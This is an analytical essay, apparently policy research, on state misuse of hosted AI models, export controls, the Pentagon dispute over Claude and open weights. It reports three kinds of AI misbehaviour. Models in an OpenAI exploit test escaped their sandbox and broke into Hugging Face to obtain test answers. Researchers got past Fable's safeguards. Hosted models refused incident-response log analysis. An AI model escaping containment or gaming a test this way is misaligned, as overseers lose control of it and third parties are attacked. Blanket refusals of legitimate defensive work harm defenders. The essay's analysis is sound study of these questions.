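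The Russian and Iranian cases support the first part. For the second part, OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* summarises reports that state-affiliated and independent Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek's model. This is weak evidence because the summary is machine-written, names no researchers and gives no starting figure. It also lists Claude Code and ChatGPT among the hackers' tools, so it does not show that they had abandoned American models. The hacker in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek's service to run attacks is a better-documented example, but may have had no connection with the state.

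Two cases in Anthropic's report provide better evidence. A defence researcher linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The software was connected to a model the researcher ran on an internal network, so it could have kept working after Anthropic banned the accounts.

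In Mali, the consultant used Claude to design a system covering all three national mobile networks and roughly 25 million SIM cards. The intelligence service runs it on its own machines with a local model. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the consultant's engineering work on Claude but did not affect the finished system.

Both operators used the hosted model to build software and a local model to run it. This makes sense for a state because building the software takes the most skill, so a stronger model helps, and the code may reveal little about individual targets. Running it involves secret data that the state wants to keep on its own systems. A provider can slow such a project if it detects it early, but not once the software has been delivered. Russian hackers needed even less from American providers for the LAMEHUG malware, which called an Alibaba model.

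### Need or convenience

Chinese officials repeatedly disguised their location and risked exposure to reach Claude, which they would have had little reason to do if their own models were good enough. A report by the American television station Fox 10 Phoenix, *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues*, quotes a remark on the irony of two China-linked operations using American AI, not Chinese models, to criticise American AI.

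But the effort these users made shows only that access was worth more to them than it cost. If a VPN and a resold account cost $50 a month, the user must value the American model at least $50 a month more than the free or domestic alternative. An analyst who just likes its prose could value it that much. The figure would have to be far higher to show that the agency depended on the model.

Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its Kimi customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic found almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic assesses as probably affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether the person was behaving abnormally.

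This user had chosen a Chinese model for sensitive work, so the case does not show that China's military needs Claude and, if anything, supports the sceptics. Moonshot was the one that wanted Claude, and it saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models, so its use of Claude does not prove that Kimi was unable to answer the question.

The case does weaken the sceptics' assumption that a state can hide by using a domestic service. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, including some from an IT worker handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. Those requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic learned this through its competitors' deception, which is not a reliable source of intelligence. Now that Anthropic has published the details, a careful agency will either check what its supplier does with its data or run the model itself.

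How much a state user needs an American model also depends on the work. Any recent model can tidy up a report to a superior. The contractor who was recruiting informants in Syria spoke no Arabic and used Claude to write in the local dialect and translate the replies. Claude helped the contractor a great deal, but a Chinese model might have helped almost as much.

Engineering work comes closer to requiring a hosted model. A weapons team in northern Yemen, which Anthropic does not tie to a government, test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. But even this team had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

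Providers' cases also leave out state users who never tried an American model, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of state work depends on one. A better test would compare the same operators' work before and after a ban. Governments may be able to do this with their own intelligence, but providers usually can't track an operator who leaves. On the public evidence, convenience explains most use of American models for office work and translation. It is plausible but unproven that state users need them to some degree for the hardest hacking and engineering, where the capability gap is larger.

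Operators can also use several models at once, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people the company banned were increasingly doing so. If one provider bans them, they lose whatever its model did best but can still use the others.

### What remains when a state gets in

Even when a provider cannot keep a state off its service, it may still be able to block access to its strongest models. The state operators in Anthropic's September report all used models weaker than Fable and Mythos. GTG-20006 still stole from several governments with those weaker models, so withholding the strongest ones only partly limits the harm. The restriction matters more for abilities that only the restricted models have.

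A state may eventually get past vetting. The Social Research Center, Russia's front organisation, had a public purpose, real employees and original research. If a similar front company applied for access to a restricted model, its staff could answer the provider's questions honestly and pass. No public case shows a state doing this, but the Center appears to have had most of what a state would need to do it.

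Keeping a state away from the strongest models also gives defenders time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen. A few months' delay helps most after a jump like that, and much less against a years-long campaign to read a ministry's email.

The control's most distinctive benefit is that states reveal their plans to the provider. In a case OpenAI published in February 2026, ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The reports exposed many operations to OpenAI, which concluded from them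 that the police were running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts whose work reports revealed how the operators tried to avoid discovery. Anthropic found a Chinese security bureau's manual on using AI for surveillance, and an Iranian organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Governments and United Nations investigators have traditionally pieced together weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a provider may see the design while the engineers are still working on it.

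This intelligence comes disproportionately from careless users, and a clever agency could plant false plans for a provider to find. A provider that keeps watching an operator also keeps serving it, which in the Chengdu case would have meant helping someone track a person who may have done nothing wrong. A short delay to identify victims is easier to defend than months of quiet observation, particularly if the model is doing the harm itself.

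When a provider publishes a case, it warns the public but also shows the operators what gave them away. Officials who read these reports can stop mentioning their employer. The provider could limit this by giving the details to governments and publishing less, but outsiders would then have even more trouble checking its claims.

Operators can also reveal information that helps identify them. In one Chinese operation, a user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the state. A government could use such evidence to support sanctions or a diplomatic protest, which an anonymous criminal does not have to fear. But a company's judgement is only a lead. Anthropic's judgement about the Syrian recruiter, for example, was made with low confidence and would be a poor basis for accusing a government.

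A provider can warn the targets of an operation without correctly identifying the state behind it. An organisation can search its network for intruders without knowing whether they are Russian or Chinese. The security bureau that briefed its superiors on dissidents abroad asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and a provider could tell the organisers that somebody was preparing to watch them. It would be much harder to help the ten private citizens in China whom a police academy student marked for "control". They live under the authorities that threaten them, and a message from an American company could put them in more danger.

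### If a state steals the weights

A state could avoid all of this by stealing a provider's weights and running the model on its own servers. A thief with a customer's key still sends every call to the provider. The Russian-speaking group that wanted the unreleased Claude model stole only customers' keys, and Anthropic says the group never got into the company's own systems.

| What the state uses | Held back from the best models? | Can the provider see its plans? | Can the provider warn its victims? |
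|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model, through covert accounts | Yes, if vetting works | Yes, if it finds the accounts | Yes, if the traffic identifies them |
| A domestic or open-weight model | Yes, by the capability gap | No, unless the service secretly forwards the calls | No, with the same exception |
| Stolen weights of the best hosted model | No | No | No |

If a state steals the model's weights, refusals won't hinder it for long, because its engineers can retrain the model to remove them. The state also gets the most capable model immediately. The provider receives no text that might reveal a plan, identify an agency or name a victim. AISI describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a persistent and irreversible risk. A stolen model poses the same kind of risk, but the thief may keep it secret. Fewer people could then misuse it, but defenders might not know to prepare.

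A model's size offers little protection against theft. GLM-5.3's weights take up 320 gigabytes, and the criminals who extorted companies with Claude's help took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider. A company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives the company far longer to notice. The limit doesn't help against an employee who can carry a copy out of the building.

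The advantage from stealing a model is also temporary. If a state's own models are six months behind, theft brings it level with the provider, but its own models should match the stolen one about six months later. Its engineers could extend the advantage by studying the weights and training the model further. Theft is therefore most attractive when the gap is wide and vetting works well. Because successful vetting gives states more reason to steal a model, protecting the weights matters as much as checking customers.

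### What British officials expect by 2028

Britain's NCSC does not expect providers to keep hostile states from using AI. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. NCSC head Richard Horne warned in November that Britain will probably face AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, as criminals and states including China and Russia use AI more. These attacks could include AI-powered malware for ransomware attacks, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

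On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55–75%. This is a serious warning, but it leaves a fair chance that no such attack will happen by then. NCSC's assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all the reasoning. The agency may know of state operations that no provider has seen.

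States are the main concern for infrastructure. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes the figure in its title from Horne. It also reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

That forecast is discouraging for control through hosted models, because a state's own model or a downloaded one may be good enough to exploit known flaws. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that Horne blamed years of underinvestment, saying that "we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap". If a provider's restrictions delay a state by six months but a water company needs five years to replace its old control systems, the company will still be exposed for most of that time.

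## Who directs the providers and who pays for their refusals

Russian and Chinese agencies have to use American models covertly, but the American government can give the providers orders. In 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its newest models, and it blacklisted the company for limiting what the military could do with Claude. It did not rely on a law about misuse by agents in either case, because the laws written for AI companies hardly deal with such misuse.

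### What the law requires of providers

Four laws set out the main safety duties of companies that develop the most capable models.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
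| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

These duties concern the model as a whole, and ordinary misuse by a customer mostly falls outside them. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reaching $1 billion would take 20,000 frauds of $50,000 each, all counted as one incident. The dating apps and the fake news sites fall below that threshold, and the Russian thefts from drone makers probably do too.

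The European rules cover more kinds of harm, because systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public security and fundamental rights. Under Articles 91 and 92, the EU's AI Office can also demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. But Article 55 lets the developer largely choose how to reduce the risks. None of the four laws specifically requires a provider to close a fraudster's account, check customers' identities, warn a victim or share a ban with a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI could do much less about everyday misuse without breaking these laws, as long as they followed their published safety plans.

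An agent builder such as HubSpot does not develop a frontier model, so these duties don't apply to it. Another rule in the EU AI Act requires companies that supply AI products to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, a fact the dating-app studio concealed. But it does not require a builder to watch for customers who use its agents to break into networks. The operator is subject to ordinary criminal law on fraud and hacking, but that helps only if the police can find the operator.

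The laws also do little for a customer whom a provider bans by mistake. A regulator can ask whether a company followed its safety plan, but none of the four laws gives a security researcher the right to appeal an account closure. In Bovens's terms, providers answer to a forum for their plans against catastrophe, but to hardly any for their daily refusals.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to everyone, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after both were released, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and access to them.

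The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

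The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone willing to switch models.

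The government had some reason to hurry. It knew of one way around the safeguards of a very capable hacking model and could not rule out a worse one. If someone had found a way to unlock all of Fable's hacking ability, attackers might have used it for weeks while hearings took place. But this risk is a better argument for a short emergency order than for an order with no end date and no stated grounds.

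Commerce loosened the order on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos. Commerce lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers bear part of the burden of the settlement.

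Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the precise terms are secret and that Commerce kept the right to bring back the controls. Commerce's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers who had built products on Fable had no say at any stage.

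The legal basis was doubtful too. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users receive answers but never see its weights or code, so nothing has been released. Regulators had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from this kind of export.

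Commerce cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order also covered a Canadian accountant. One company sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

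In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has an obvious interest in criticising an order against itself, but its distinction between such a process and the directive is sound. The directive made Anthropic obey the government without making either of them answer to the people who lost access.

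A provider that had verified every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. So identity checks designed to keep out banned criminals would also make it easier for a government to cut off foreigners, because the government could do so without angering its own voters and companies.

### Defenders whose requests looked like attacks

An agent attacked Hugging Face on 9 July. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. To find out what the agent had done, Hugging Face wanted a language model to read a log of more than 17,000 events. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the company first tried hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

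Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own servers. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

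Anthropic had tightened Fable's safeguards less than two weeks earlier to satisfy the government. Nobody has shown that the new classifier caused these refusals, and Opus refused too, so the problem was probably older. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are likely to be harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wide margin only slightly inconveniences most users, because they can rephrase a question or use another model, but it harms someone with an intruder in the network much more.

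OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers it applies to customers to see the models' full ability. The test environment let the models install software packages but had no direct internet connection. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages, used it to escape, and eventually reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

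The case for hosted models as a point of control assumes that a provider watches its customers. In this case OpenAI was running the models itself, so the checks on customers did not apply. Its security staff noticed unusual activity, but Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that the company realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face went public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI had all the control over these models that a provider can have, but Hugging Face stopped the attack, on its own servers.

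California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the escape. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can also count, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the escape met that condition.

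David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, responded to the refusals by arguing that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders under attack cannot use tools that refuse to look at malicious code. His business depends on open models, which gives him a reason to favour them. But the company was more careful in its own disclosure. It recommended having a capable self-hosted model ready before an emergency, and added that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

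Vetted access might have prevented the problem, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for defenders only after the incident. A provider could offer approval within minutes during an attack to organisations it can recognise, but criminals would try to get it too by posing as victims. Approval in advance is safer, though small firms that have never thought about an attack are unlikely to apply.

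### The Pentagon dispute

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to put a clause allowing any lawful use into AI contracts. Anthropic refused the clause. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Defense Department ordered its offices to remove it within 180 days.

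The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic answered that it cannot control its models once they are in place. Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. A commander who plans an operation around a model does need to know that the model will work, whatever the supplier thinks.

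That argument would justify buying from another provider, but the government went further and issued orders that banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In August the judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company.

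On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite conclusion, by two votes to one, on a parallel decision under a different law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, for instance to deny its use. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and others with bad intentions. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so the supplier's motive did not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who objected that this reading makes a risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its account quotes both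 sides.

The majority did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, and its judgment covers only what the department may exclude from its own systems and those of its contractors. The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. But the majority's reasoning would apply to any provider that is a useful point of control, because a provider able to refuse service to criminals could also refuse it to an army, which has to treat that power as a weakness in its supplies.

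The two disputes also put opposite pressures on Anthropic. The Pentagon objected that it restricted Claude too much, and the Commerce Department objected that Fable's restrictions were too easy to get around. These complaints are consistent if the government wants full use of a model for itself and tight limits on everyone else.

### Why honest customers leave

All three episodes gave customers who were not misusing models a reason to depend less on hosted ones. Companies abroad learned that the American government could cut them off within hours, defenders learned that their tools might fail during an attack, and the Pentagon decided that it did not want a supplier with a veto.

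Whether a customer should leave depends on how likely an interruption is and how much it would cost. Suppose a hosted model is worth $100,000 a year more to a company than the best substitute, and each day without any model costs the company $20,000. An interruption as long as Fable's would cost $360,000, so the company should leave if the chance of one is above about 28% a year (100,000 ÷ 360,000).

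If the company keeps a substitute ready and can switch within a day, the same interruption costs about $25,000: $20,000 for the lost day and nearly $5,000 for 17 days with a weaker model. At that cost, leaving the hosted model would make no sense even if an interruption were certain every year. Most companies should therefore keep using the hosted model and prepare a spare. Spencer Fane similarly suggests that clients use contracts requiring suppliers to show they can substitute another model. Preparing a spare is harder when the model is deeply embedded, like the one DoorDash would need six months to replace.

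Customers who prepare a spare model still weaken the provider's position. The provider cannot see work that moves to another model, and honest customers' money pays for better hosting and easier software that criminals can use too. This makes *S* smaller, so a banned operator loses less by switching. Losing honest customers can make detection more accurate, however. If half the 10 million accounts in the classifier example left and all the malicious ones stayed, the number of false flags would fall by half, and the share of correct flags would rise from just under 1% to nearly 2%. But a provider with fewer customers has less money to stay ahead of the substitutes.

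There is little evidence that customers have left because of these episodes. Hugging Face did move one important job to a self-hosted model. The Pentagon removed Claude by order, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also acknowledged in its June statement that keeping customers' data for 30 days had real costs for its business.

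Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway had been rising since April, before any of the summer's events, and more than doubled between June and late August. The increase may partly reflect customers reacting to those events, but new models and price could also explain it. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in June and July, and most companies that explain a switch mention price. A better test would compare companies that used Fable before 12 June with similar companies that used only Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. If the Fable users moved more of their work elsewhere in the following months than the others did, the interruption would be a likely cause.

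Customers can also influence a provider by threatening to leave. Anthropic launched Fable with a very broad classifier for biology and spent several weeks rewriting its rules to let more harmless work through. Anthropic says it planned to start cautiously and refine the classifier later, and a more precise classifier is an improvement. But a provider that is losing customers may be tempted to let through requests that it should block, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from refinement.

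### The July dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, responded with an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and many more signed later.

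Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But its signers argue that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They write that concentrating the best abilities in a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few companies. Open models let many organisations look for flaws and build defences.

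Fortune (2026) questioned how genuine the companies' support was. Nvidia sells more chips when companies run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. But OpenAI and Google also signed, although they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

The June directive is the best evidence for the signers' point about concentration, since one letter to one company took a model away from all its users. When fewer companies serve capable models, it is easier to exclude a criminal from all of them, but people also lose more when one of those companies makes a mistake or receives an order. The signers' letter covers only the losses.

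Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed. He replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI, a danger that does not depend on whether that government's models are open. In the reply, which Anthropic published, he called for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

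Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from ordinary materials, while a defence would take years to deliver. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

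Which side is right about defenders depends partly on the field. Hugging Face's experience supports the signers in computer security, where one model can find a flaw and help fix it within hours. A vaccine takes much longer to test, make and distribute. Welcoming open models that are good at hacking is therefore consistent with withholding weights that would help someone start a pandemic.

Amodei did not answer the argument about single points of failure. His testing proposal would also be difficult to carry out because, as he acknowledges, it would have to be global and include China. An American test could keep a model off American servers but could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights. Mandatory tests might also burden Anthropic's competitors, although Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

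### Privacy, competition and unequal access

A provider that searches every call for misuse also examines the work of people who have done nothing wrong. The June settlement makes this more sensitive, because Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports before publication. A European company that competes with American ones for contracts may wonder what counts as a significant pattern. Providers can meet much of this objection by using automated systems that send alerts to the company's own security team to handle, and by passing only confirmed cases to the government. Individuals have no security team, so they would need an outside auditor to check what the provider reads and what it gives to officials.

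Providers can exclude competitors as well as criminals. OpenAI has said it will cut off Cursor, whose coding agent competes with its own. The government can also distort competition. When it approved more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos in June, their competitors had to wait. RUSI notes that being named a trusted partner may be valuable in itself, and that a company negotiating alone with the government has little power to refuse its terms.

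Customers can go elsewhere, as Cursor did, but a criminal can usually do the same. A better answer would be for providers to publish their criteria for access and give applicants a way to appeal. A provider could then still keep out a proven fraudster, but would find it harder to exclude a competitor by calling it a security risk. Publishing all of its signals would help criminals avoid detection, so whoever reviews an appeal might have to see some evidence that the applicant could not.

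Access is least equal between countries. During the June restrictions, a hospital in Lyon and one in Boston lost the same model, but on 26 June the US government partly lifted the restrictions only for American organisations. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards national models and open weights. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" model, and Singapore is building its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

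Some of these projects would exist anyway, for reasons of language, industry or prestige. But every government that builds on an open-weight model because it distrusts Washington adds support for an alternative that American providers cannot supervise.

The best defence of unequal access is that some abilities are dangerous enough to justify giving them to a few defenders first. A bank in Nairobi gains little if criminals get a new hacking tool on the same day as its security staff. This justifies choosing people who can fix widely used software, whatever their nationality, so it gives no reason to exclude a Kenyan engineer who maintains such software while admitting an American company that does not. Vetting foreigners individually takes more work than checking a passport, and some will have credentials that an American company finds hard to verify. Providers could share that work with foreign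 governments and security institutes, which know their own hospitals, banks and researchers better.
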